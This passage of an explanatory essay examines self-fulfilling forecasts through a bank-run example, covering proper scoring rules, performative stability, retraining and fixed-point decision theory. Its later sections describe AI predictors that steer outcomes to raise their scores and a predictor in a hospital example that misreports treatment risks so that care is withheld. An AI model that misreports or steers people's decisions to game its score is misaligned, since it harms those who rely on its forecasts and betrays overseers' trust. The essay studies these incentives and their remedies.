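The table splits each expected score into the score an honest forecaster would expect, given the chance that results from the forecast, and the loss from publishing a figure that differs from that chance.

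| Printed forecast | Resulting chance of a run | Honest score at that chance | Loss from inaccuracy | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1% | 8.2% | 0.849 | 0.005 | 0.844 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.820 | 0 | 0.820 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 | 0 | 0.520 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.820 | 0 | 0.820 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.898 | 0.006 | 0.892 |

An editor who prints "100 percent" overstates the danger of a run by 5.4 percentage points, which lowers the score by only 0.006. But the forecast also frightens more depositors into withdrawing, which makes a run more likely and therefore easier to predict. This adds 0.078 to the score. The best report near the calm end, about 3.1 percent, similarly gains by understating the danger and reassuring people, but it still scores lower than the forecast of 100 percent.

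Other proper scoring rules can have the same effect. The *logarithmic rule* scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, and Oesterheld and colleagues point out that developers train large language models with an equivalent measure. The editor could not risk printing "100 percent" under this rule, because a certain forecast that turned out wrong would receive an infinite penalty. The best report would be about 97 percent, which would make the actual chance about 94 percent.

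An editor can have a reason to misreport even when only one forecast is self-fulfilling. If a forecast of p makes the chance of the event f(p) = 0.3 + 0.2p, the only self-fulfilling forecast is 37.5 percent. This honest forecast has an expected quadratic score of 0.531. A forecast of 33.3 percent makes the chance 36.7 percent, so it is wrong, but its expected score is slightly higher, at 0.533.

Strictly proper scoring rules make honesty the only best policy in ordinary cases, but Oesterheld and colleagues prove that all of them have this problem. For any such rule and any forecast strictly between 0 and 1, there is a reaction map whose only fixed point is that forecast and whose slope is always below 1 in absolute value, yet on which some other report scores higher. They also show that if a smooth map is drawn at random from a suitably broad distribution, the probability that an honest forecast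 strictly between 0 and 1 has the highest expected score is zero.

The reason is that a small departure from honesty carries a very small penalty. If the editor prints 91 percent instead of 90, the chance of a run rises to about 90.6 percent. The penalty for inaccuracy is only 0.00003, because it depends on the square of the error, while the gain from making the run easier to predict is 0.01. Honesty is optimal only if no such gain is available, for example because the forecast does not affect the event.

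### How large the errors are

With the quadratic score and two outcomes, the error of the best report is at most the steepest slope of the map times the report's distance from 50 percent. In the example with a slope of 0.2 and a report of 33.3 percent, this limit is 0.2 × 16.7, or 3.3 percentage points, which equals the error we found. So when a forecast has little influence on the outcome, the score gives the forecaster no incentive to make a large error.

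Oesterheld and colleagues used simulations to measure the errors with straight-line maps. For slopes up to 0.5, the worst errors were as large as the theory allows, for example 10 percentage points at a slope of 0.2 and 25 points at a slope of 0.5. At steeper slopes the errors shrank, because the map approached the identity map, on which every forecast is accurate.

They also generated 1,000 random maps for events with five possible outcomes, of which 948 gave a result within the time limit. They measured the error as the straight-line distance between the reported probabilities and the true ones. The average error was 0.100 and the median was 0.076. Moving seven percentage points of probability from one outcome to another gives a distance of about 0.1. The position of the fixed point affected the error more than the strength of the forecast's influence did.

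These maps are simple, and each has only one fixed point except in degenerate cases. The simulations therefore measure how far a score-maximizing forecaster would depart from honesty, but not which forecast it would favor when several are self-fulfilling.

### Changing the scoring rule

For events with two outcomes, a designer can choose a scoring rule that makes the errors as small as desired, if the steepness of the reaction map has a known limit. Oesterheld and colleagues use rules in which the stakes grow exponentially with the forecast probability. If the expected score of an honest forecast p is e⁵⁰ᵖ, the best report on the bank-run map is about 92.7 percent and the resulting chance is about 91.6 percent. The error falls from 5.4 percentage points to 1.1.

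Even with the remedy, the editor expects a better score from some self-fulfilling forecasts than from others. Under any proper scoring rule, the expected score of an honest forecast is a *convex* function of the forecast, which means its graph never rises above the straight line joining two of its points. The best expected score among several self-fulfilling forecasts therefore belongs to the lowest or the highest forecast. Under the exponential rule above, the expected score of an honest forecast rises as the forecast goes from 0 to 1, so the editor does best near 90 percent. If the designer had applied the same formula to the probability of no run, the editor would have done best near 10 percent.

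This exponential rule also has a practical drawback: it penalizes a mistake more than 4,000 times as heavily when the true chance is two thirds as when it is one half. A human forecaster might have millions of dollars at stake in one case and a few cents in the other, and a machine-learning system might learn to forecast well only where the stakes are high. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule that guarantees small errors has a large imbalance of this kind, which grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

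Even this remedy fails if the newspaper has to give probabilities for three outcomes, such as a run, a quiet week and a takeover by another bank. If we know only a limit on how strongly the forecast can affect these probabilities, no proper scoring rule can guarantee an arbitrarily small error. When the influence is weak, the smallest error that any rule can guarantee shrinks no faster than the influence does. A better rule can therefore lower the guaranteed error only up to a point, and to lower it further the designer would have to reduce the forecast's influence.

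The forecaster could also correct a draft repeatedly, each time treating the current chance of a run as given, instead of maximizing the expected score of the forecast together with its effects. This can lead to a self-fulfilling forecast without giving the forecaster any incentive to push events toward a more predictable outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues find that prediction markets also end up close to a fixed point if each trader is small, since no single trader gains much by moving the price to influence the event.

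They suggest that an AI predictor trained this way could be safer, because it would not be choosing among fixed points to pursue a goal. But its first draft would still determine which fixed point it reached.

### Calibrated forecasts and poor equilibria

Calibration, the standard Perdomo uses, doesn't reward the forecaster for making events more predictable. The forecaster doesn't need to know the reaction map in advance, because an algorithm can learn from a record of forecasts and outcomes. Its calibration error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations, so four times as much data roughly halves the error.

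A calibrated forecaster can still give forecasts that are much less informative than they could have been. Perdomo proves that a forecaster who is calibrated relative to a set of rival methods has an average squared error at least as low as any of theirs *on the data that the forecaster's own predictions produced*. This condition matters because the rival methods would have produced different data if they had been used instead.

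In the mayor's urn example, the bridge closes with whatever probability the newspaper prints. If the newspaper prints "50 percent" every week, the bridge closes about half the time and the average squared error is 0.25. A critic who rescores the same record with "0 percent" for every week gets an average squared error of 0.5. But if the newspaper had printed "0 percent" each week, the bridge would never have closed and the error would have been zero. On this map, 50 percent is the worst of all self-fulfilling forecasts, even though it looks like the best when scored against the record it produced. Perdomo constructs a similar case in which a perfectly calibrated predictor has the largest error of any in the comparison.

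The bank-run map has a milder version of this problem. If the newspaper always prints "60 percent", the expected squared error is 0.24. Scored on the outcomes from those same weeks, a constant forecast of 10 percent would have an expected error of 0.49, and one of 90 percent an expected error of 0.33. Either would have had an expected error of only 0.09 if the newspaper had printed it instead, but an editor looking only at past forecasts and outcomes could not know that.

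## Why choosing between self-fulfilling forecasts is choosing an outcome

Forecasts of 10 and 90 percent earn the editor the same expected score but have very different effects on the town. In a hundred towns like this one, each with its own bank and newspaper, about ten banks will have a run if all the newspapers print "10 percent", and about ninety will if they all print "90 percent". The two forecasts are equally accurate, so the difference of about eighty bank runs is due entirely to which one the newspapers printed.

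The argument behind this example has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Several forecasts would each be accurate if the newspaper printed them.
2. Accuracy does not favor one of them for any reason that people in the town care about.
3. The newspaper prints one of them.
4. If it had printed a different one, the outcome, or the probability of the outcome, would have been different.
5. So the selection rule that picks the forecast also determines the outcome or its probability.

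Premise 1 is about the depositors and may well be false for a particular bank. In Arifovic and Jiang's laboratory bank, people followed random forecasts in both directions from start to finish in only four of eighteen sessions.

Premise 2 allows for scoring rules that give one accurate forecast a higher score than another. But the higher score goes to the forecast whose outcome is easier to predict, whether or not that outcome is good for depositors.

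Premise 4 holds only if the reaction map describes causes. Boeken and colleagues make this explicit by writing the map with the operator do(F), which in the theory of causation means setting the forecast to F rather than just observing that it was F. Without this condition, the argument would also apply to cases where the forecast has no effect on the outcome. Suppose a reliable navigator is confident that the hotel is on the left only when it is on the left, and likewise for the right. Each confident belief is accurate whenever the navigator holds it, but becoming confident does not move the hotel.

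The newspaper is only one cause of a run. The bank's contract and the depositors' fears explain why 10, 60 and 90 percent are the accurate forecasts, and the selection rule only determines which of the three the newspaper publishes.

Declaring the truth-teller true is just as arbitrary, but it has no such effect. A logician who does so must give matching values to sentences that depend on it, such as "The truth-teller is true or grass can fly," but the declaration doesn't change snow or banks. If the mayor promised to close the bridge whenever logicians declared the truth-teller true, their declaration would affect the bridge, but only through the mayor's response to it.

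### Some possible selection rules

The table applies several rules to the bank-run map.

| Selection rule | Forecast printed | What the choice depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a draft until it stops changing | 10 or 90 percent, unless the draft is exactly 60 | Whether the first draft is below or above 60 percent |
| Search upward from 0 for an accurate figure | 10 percent | The direction of the search |
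| Search downward from 100 | 90 percent | The direction of the search |
| Draw one of the three accurate figures at random | 10, 60 or 90 percent | The draw |
| Print the accurate figure closest to the chance of a run without a forecast | 10 percent if that chance is below 35 percent, 90 percent if it is above 75, otherwise 60 | How depositors behave without a forecast |
| Print the accurate figure with the lowest chance of a run | 10 percent | A judgment that runs are bad |

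None of these rules is neutral. A random draw gives the town a 53 percent chance of a run when a 10 percent chance was available, even though the draw may look impartial. A programmer might choose the direction of a search without considering its effect on banks.

The accurate forecasts may all be far from what would have happened without a forecast, so even the rule of staying as close as possible to that outcome, which sounds the least intrusive, can change it greatly. Suppose a donor plans to give a charity £1 million, but first asks the charity to forecast the gift, then gives £1 less than the forecast, or nothing if the forecast is zero. The only accurate forecast is zero, whether the donor had planned to give £1 million or £5 million.

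### Taking the best fixed point

*Fixed-point decision theory*, or FixDT, makes the choice openly. Scott Garrabrant, one of the designers of the logical inductor, gave the theory its name. An agent in this theory does not start with probabilities. It starts with a function b that takes any set of probabilities p and returns the probabilities b(p) that the agent thinks would be accurate if it adopted p. For a single event, b is the agent's own estimate of the reaction map. The agent then has to meet two requirements:

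- The *epistemic constraint* is that the probabilities it adopts must be a fixed point, so that b(p) = p.
- The *instrumental constraint* is that, among the fixed points, it must adopt the one with the highest expected utility.

If b is continuous, Brouwer's theorem guarantees that the agent can meet the first requirement. In Greaves's example, a jumper's chance of clearing a chasm equals their credence that they will clear it, so a jumper who wants to live should be certain of success. An editor who wants the bank to survive should print "10 percent".

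FixDT can treat ordinary actions in the same way. Suppose an engineer wires a robot's motor to run exactly when the robot's credence that it will run is above 3/4. Credences of 0 and 1 are then both self-fulfilling, and the robot starts the motor by adopting a credence of 1. The theory needs no separate list of actions, because an action is something that responds to the agent's probabilities. If you accept this picture, the conclusion of the numbered argument is almost trivial, since the theory defines making a decision as picking one of several self-fulfilling forecasts.

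But the instrumental constraint does not specify whose utility counts. An editor who had bet on the bank's collapse could fully follow FixDT and print "90 percent". Both this editor and the public-spirited one would be honest, and checking their accuracy could not reveal which of them had placed the bet.

### Why honest reporters may drift toward more bank runs

The example of Popular News Network, an imaginary broadcaster, shows how good intentions and an accurate record could still lead to a bad outcome. The network regularly forecasts the number of bank runs in the country. Its policy is to be as accurate as it can and, when several forecasts would be accurate, to choose the one with the fewest runs. Yet the number of runs keeps growing. The network's analysts discover that, whatever the forecast, there are on average about 5 percent more runs than it predicts.

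Suppose there were 20 runs last week, so the reporters forecast 20 for this week. There are 21, so they forecast 21 for next week, and so on. After 15 weeks there are about 42 runs a week. A forecast of no runs would have been accurate, but it is an unstable fixed point, so if the reporters start with any higher forecast and honestly correct it each week, they move further away from zero.

The executives might ask the reporters to forecast 10 percent fewer runs than the week before. If viewers believed the figures, the number of runs would fall from 20 a week to fewer than nine a week over the same 15 weeks. However, every forecast would still be too low, and everyone in the newsroom would know it. Viewers who found out about the policy could add the missing 10 percent back, and then the number of runs would start growing again.

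FixDT has a related problem, because an agent has to learn how the world reacts to its forecasts before it can pick the best fixed point. Suppose the town's newspaper editor is considering two hypotheses about the depositors. The true one is that they follow the bank-run map, and the false one is that the chance of a run always ends up halfway between the printed forecast and 90 percent. The editor averages the two, and a weight of only 20 percent on the false hypothesis is enough to leave the average with a single fixed point, at 90 percent. The editor prints "90 percent", and the chance of a run is 90 percent, as both hypotheses predict. Nothing that happens afterwards counts against the false hypothesis, so the editor never learns that "10 percent" would also have been accurate.

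If the editor ever prints a figure near 10 percent, the evidence begins to help. A forecast of 12 percent leads to a chance of about 10.9 percent, which favors a hypothesis that pulls the forecast down toward 10. Near the unstable fixed point at 60 percent, the evidence misleads. A forecast of 62 percent leads to a chance of about 62.4 percent, so a hypothesis that correctly places a fixed point at 60 loses credit for pulling the forecast down. A learner that rewards hypotheses for pulling the forecast toward the resulting chance can therefore find stable fixed points but not unstable ones. This is a serious limitation when the good fixed point is unstable, as it is for Popular News Network.

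This argument is a sketch, not a proof, and it applies only to learners of this kind. An editor could print "55 percent" for a while, then "65 percent", see that outcomes fell below the first figure and rose above the second, and infer that a fixed point lay between them. But these figures would probably be wrong, so the epistemic constraint forbids printing them. The method would also be very slow, because a forecast of 55 percent is off by only 1.2 percentage points, and the editor would need about 7,100 such forecasts for the error to be twice the typical chance variation.

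### How retraining lets the starting point decide

Machine-learning developers face the same choice when people act on their models' predictions. In a 2020 paper with Juan Perdomo and Tijana Zrnic, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguished two senses in which a model can be best. A model is *performatively stable* if no other model would do better on the data that people produce in response to the first model. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model would do better when we judge each model on the data people would produce in response to it.

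Their example is a coin whose bias depends partly on a visible feature, such as its color, and partly on the forecast. Suppose a red coin has a 70 percent chance of heads if the forecast is 50 percent, and this chance rises by 0.2 points for every point the forecast exceeds 50. The stable forecast is 75 percent, because the chance of heads is then also 75 percent. The optimal forecast, which minimizes average squared error, is 83.3 percent. It is inaccurate, because it raises the chance of heads to only 76.7 percent. But its average squared error is 0.183, compared with 0.188 for the stable forecast, because the higher chance of heads makes the coin easier to predict.

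Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under a strictly proper scoring rule, a probability forecast is performatively stable if and only if it is a fixed point. Developers can look for a stable model by *retraining*, which means releasing a model, collecting the data that follow, fitting a new model to those data, and repeating. With a proper scoring rule and plenty of data, each new forecast equals the chance that resulted from the previous one, as it does when the editor corrects a draft.

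If the model has little influence on the data, the starting point does not matter. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a condition, similar to the one in Banach's theorem, under which retraining leads to the same stable model from every starting point. The condition depends on how much the data change when the model changes, how much the slope of the loss changes when the data change, and how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) extends this kind of result to cases where the best new prediction is a linear function of the old one plus a term that may change from round to round. Two developers who started with different models would end up with nearly the same one.

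When a model has more influence, this guarantee no longer applies. On the bank-run map, a model first trained on data from years when 30 percent of such banks had a run will end up at 10 percent, while one first trained on data from panic years, when 70 percent had a run, will end up at 90 percent. The developers need not have any view about bank runs. They may have chosen the data because those records had been digitized.

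The outcome can also depend on luck. If developers retrain on outcomes from only 25 towns at a time, the observed share of runs will typically be off by about ten percentage points. An error that size could easily push a forecast of 58 percent past 60 and on toward 90.

When predictions strongly influence outcomes, there may be no single stable model, or one may be too hard to compute. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) therefore looks for stable *mixtures*, in which the developer picks a model at random from a collection that is stable on average. The random draw determines which model people face.

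### Learning and steering

A prediction that affects what it predicts can become more accurate in two ways. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these *learning*, where a new model fits current conditions better, and *steering*, where the new model changes conditions so that they are easier to predict. To separate the two, they score the new model on the data that people produced under the old model. The rest of its score comes from the change in the data.

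Suppose the newspaper has been printing "60 percent" and the editor is considering a change. The table shows the average squared errors already worked out for the bank-run map and adds the part due to steering.

| New forecast | Error if the chance of a run stayed at 60 percent | Change due to steering | Error after depositors react |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 10 percent | 0.49 | −0.40 | 0.09 |
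| 90 percent | 0.33 | −0.24 | 0.09 |

Either change would improve the newspaper's accuracy entirely through steering. The same is true of any improvement that comes from switching between self-fulfilling forecasts. A self-fulfilling forecast is already the best possible one for the conditions it creates, so the editor can't improve it by learning more about them. A different forecast can score better only by changing those conditions.

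Steering can be good. The town would be glad if the newspaper steered it from 60 percent to 10. But an editor can't defend the move as following the data, because the data from the weeks when the forecast was "60 percent" support that forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such stable points to echo chambers, where nothing we hear challenges what we already believe.

### Can a predictor choose without having aims?

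It seems odd to say that a computer program chooses a bank run when it only corrects its drafts, wants nothing, and has never considered what a bank run is like.

The numbered argument needs only the claim that the program's output makes a difference to the outcome. This is weaker than the claim that the program intends the outcome, which would be odd. Railway points jammed in the left position send every train left without intending to, and passengers still have a reason to ask which way the points are set.

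A predictor's intentions affect how we should expect it to behave. Unlike a predictor that maximizes its score, one that only corrects its drafts will not look for ways to make the world more predictable. But it also has no tendency to avoid a forecast that would cause a disaster if its corrections lead there, so its safety depends on someone having checked which forecast it will settle on.

Developers also can't be sure that a predictor will stay aimless. Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2025) describes several ways steering could arise without anyone intending it. A model may learn to search for the prediction with the best expected score. Competition between companies may favor models whose predictions come true, for whatever reason. A model trained only on historical data may behave unexpectedly once its predictions start to affect events. Oesterheld and colleagues add that developers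 who compare several training methods and keep the one with the highest total score may select for steering, even if they designed each training step to prevent it.

### Audiences and rival forecasters

One might reply that the depositors decide the outcome, since they withdraw the money. If everyone ignored the newspaper, its forecast would have no effect.

*Price as Focal Point* (2026), a paper on prediction markets and elections, argues that a forecast can fulfil itself only if it becomes common knowledge and stays so long enough to organize what people do. Campaign donors and journalists also follow polls, debates and parties' internal figures, so a market price may have little effect. A confident forecast can even defeat itself if the favorite's supporters decide they don't need to vote.

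These are reasons to doubt premise 1 in a particular case. If the depositors would ignore a forecast of a run, that forecast is not self-fulfilling and the newspaper has no choice to make. If they would follow either forecast, their reactions don't determine which one the newspaper publishes. No single depositor can determine that either, because each does better by doing what the others do.

A forecast may also lead people to do something they had not considered. Suppose the owner of a company with modest profits asks a trusted predictor what next year's profit will be. If the answer is zero, the owner may assume there is a hidden problem and close the company. If the answer is ten times the usual profit, the owner may look for the one risky project that could earn that much and put all the company's money into it. The owner makes the decision in both cases, but the predictor's answer determines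 which option the owner considers.

The objection that most forecasters are too small to matter is harder to answer. Suppose a hundred newspapers serve the town and the depositors respond to the average forecast. If 99 print "10 percent" and one prints "90 percent", the average is 10.8 percent and the chance of a run is about 10.3 percent. The dissenting newspaper has hardly changed that chance, and its forecast is badly wrong. Given what the others print, each newspaper has only one roughly accurate forecast it can make.

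But all hundred newspapers could print "90 percent" and also be right. Competition spreads the choice among them without giving any of them a reason to prefer calm to panic. Having many small forecasters doesn't guarantee an accurate result either. In the prediction market that Oesterheld and colleagues model, the forecast is an average weighted by each trader's capital, so one trader with a lot of capital can make it wrong even though all the small traders are right.

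How much a forecaster can steer outcomes depends on the market. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner define a firm's *performative power* as the largest average change it could cause in people's data by changing what its algorithm does. They compare a firm without this power to a seller who has to accept the market price. In one simple model, a monopoly has the most power, while two firms with interchangeable services have none, because users can switch.

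Some real firms are not small in this sense. In an experiment that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe, consistently moving a search result down from first place changed its traffic by as much as 66 percent. They combine this figure with assumptions about where a site's visitors come from to estimate that a dominant search engine could influence about 30 percent of the traffic to a competitor's site. Likewise, if the hundred newspapers all bought their forecasts from the same supplier, they would have the same influence as a single newspaper with all their readers.

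### Silence and forecasts that nobody reads

The editor could refuse to print a forecast whenever more than one would be accurate, but printing nothing also leads to an outcome, so it is just another option. Once readers had worked out the policy, they would also infer from a blank space that a run and calm were both possible.

A better idea is to base the forecast on occasions when nobody reads it. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that most earlier work on AI predictors tried to eliminate the predictor's influence, for example by asking it about a world it could not affect. The town could do this with a lottery. Every Friday the editor seals a forecast in an envelope, and the mayor then draws a number from 1 to 10. On a 10, the mayor burns the envelope and the newspaper appears without a forecast. Otherwise the newspaper prints the forecast. Only the burned forecasts count toward the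 editor's score.

Nobody reads a burned forecast, so it can't frighten anyone into a run. If the chance of a run is 20 percent in weeks without a published forecast, the editor does best to write "20 percent" every time. Only one forecast is accurate for the weeks that are scored, so the editor no longer has several fixed points to choose from and gains nothing by steering the outcome.

This has two drawbacks for the town. It goes without a forecast in about one week in ten, and the forecasts it does read describe a different situation from the one it is in. If depositors responded to "20 percent" as they would to an ordinary forecast, the chance of a run would be 15.8 percent. The gap could be much larger for an epidemic, since the envelope might contain "many cases" and the policymakers who read it would then prevent them. Such a forecast is still useful as a warning of what will happen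 if nobody acts on a forecast, provided readers understand it that way.

The lottery gives part of the choice to whoever decides what appears in the weeks without a forecast. A blank space, a standard notice saying "The bank is sound" and a reprint of an old forecast could each affect the depositors differently. The editor may also still influence those weeks. Depositors who have read "90 percent" for nine weeks will probably still be nervous in the tenth, so a run would be likely even if the mayor burned that week's forecast. To prevent this, the town would need occasions that earlier forecasts had not affected.

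### Forecasts for each possible response

The editor could instead predict what will happen under each possible response and let someone else choose the response. This removes the forecast's influence if the forecast affects the outcome only through the response. But Boeken and colleagues point out that a conditional forecast can affect which condition occurs. Nobody can then check the forecasts for the other conditions, because those conditions never occurred.

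Hudson shows how a predictor could exploit this. A hospital gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70 percent. Patients of a certain type have a 90 percent chance of dying without extra care and a 20 percent chance with it. No forecast is accurate for them, because one above 70 percent brings the care that lowers their risk to 20 percent, and any other leaves their risk at 90 percent. The forecast with the best expected score is exactly 70 percent, the highest that doesn't trigger extra care.

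Now the hospital asks for two figures, the risk of death with extra care and the risk without it. An honest predictor reports 20 percent with care and 90 percent without. The hospital gives the care, and the predictor's average squared error is 0.16. A dishonest predictor reports 95 percent with care and 90 percent without. Care now looks harmful, so the hospital withholds it, and 90 percent of the patients die, as predicted. The error is only 0.09, because no patient gets the care and the false figure of 95 percent is never checked.

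According to a 2010 result by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, no *symmetric* scoring rule for a single predictor can solve this problem. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so its designer does not have to decide which are good. Hudson solves the problem by using at least two predictors. Each predictor's score is its accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others, so the scores always add to zero. For each action, the hospital believes the most favorable forecast, and then takes the action that looks best.

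Suppose both predictors report a 95 percent chance of death with care and 90 percent without. Their scores cancel out, so neither gains from deaths being easy to predict. If one switches to the honest figure of 20 percent with care, the hospital gives the care. The honest predictor's error is then 0.16 and the other's is 0.72, so the honest one wins by 0.56. Exaggerating the benefits of a useless treatment fails similarly, because the hospital tries the treatment and a rival who gave the true figure wins.

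Hudson's theorem applies to two or more predictors who all know the true probabilities. Honest reporting by all of them is an equilibrium, and in every equilibrium the decision-maker takes the action they would most prefer if they knew the truth. Predictors have a positive incentive to be honest about the action the decision-maker takes, but for the other actions they simply gain nothing by lying. A further theorem shows that any symmetric scoring rule that achieves this must have the same zero-sum form, so developers are unlikely to arrive at such a rule by accident.

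Hudson also tested the idea in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated decision-maker tended to choose the actions that looked best in the forecasts. Models trained in the ordinary way learned to steer the decision-maker toward actions with predictable results. They became very accurate about the chosen actions, but their accuracy across all eight actions rose and then dropped sharply, and the decision-maker stopped benefiting from further training. With zero-sum training, accuracy and the decision-maker's results both kept improving.

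In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to steer. The most effective treatment made each model compete against a slightly different version of itself, which reduced the steering faster and further than removing the reward for it.

A simulation of this size is weak evidence about forecasts of real events. The theorem also assumes that all the predictors have the same information. Rival forecasters seldom do, although the method still worked in the simulation when the competing predictions differed slightly. The decision-maker's list of actions must also be detailed enough. In Hudson's example, a diner asks for predictions about several restaurants but not about the dishes. A predictor can still influence what the diner orders, perhaps by forecasting a disappointing meal so that the diner picks something cheap.

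Our town has a similar difficulty. The mayor could ask two predictors for the chance of a run with and without a deposit guarantee. With a credible guarantee, only one answer is accurate. Without one, the chance still depends on what the depositors read, so if the newspaper prints the predictors' answer, 10, 60 and 90 percent could each be accurate again.

To close this gap, the mayor could treat each possible headline as an action and privately ask the predictors what would follow it. Honest predictors would report that "10 percent" leads to a 10 percent chance of a run and "90 percent" to a 90 percent chance. They would also report that "0 percent" leads to an 8.1 percent chance, which is lower than the chance under any accurate headline. The choice of outcome would then pass from the predictors to the mayor, who would also have to decide whether to print a false figure to make a run slightly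 less likely.
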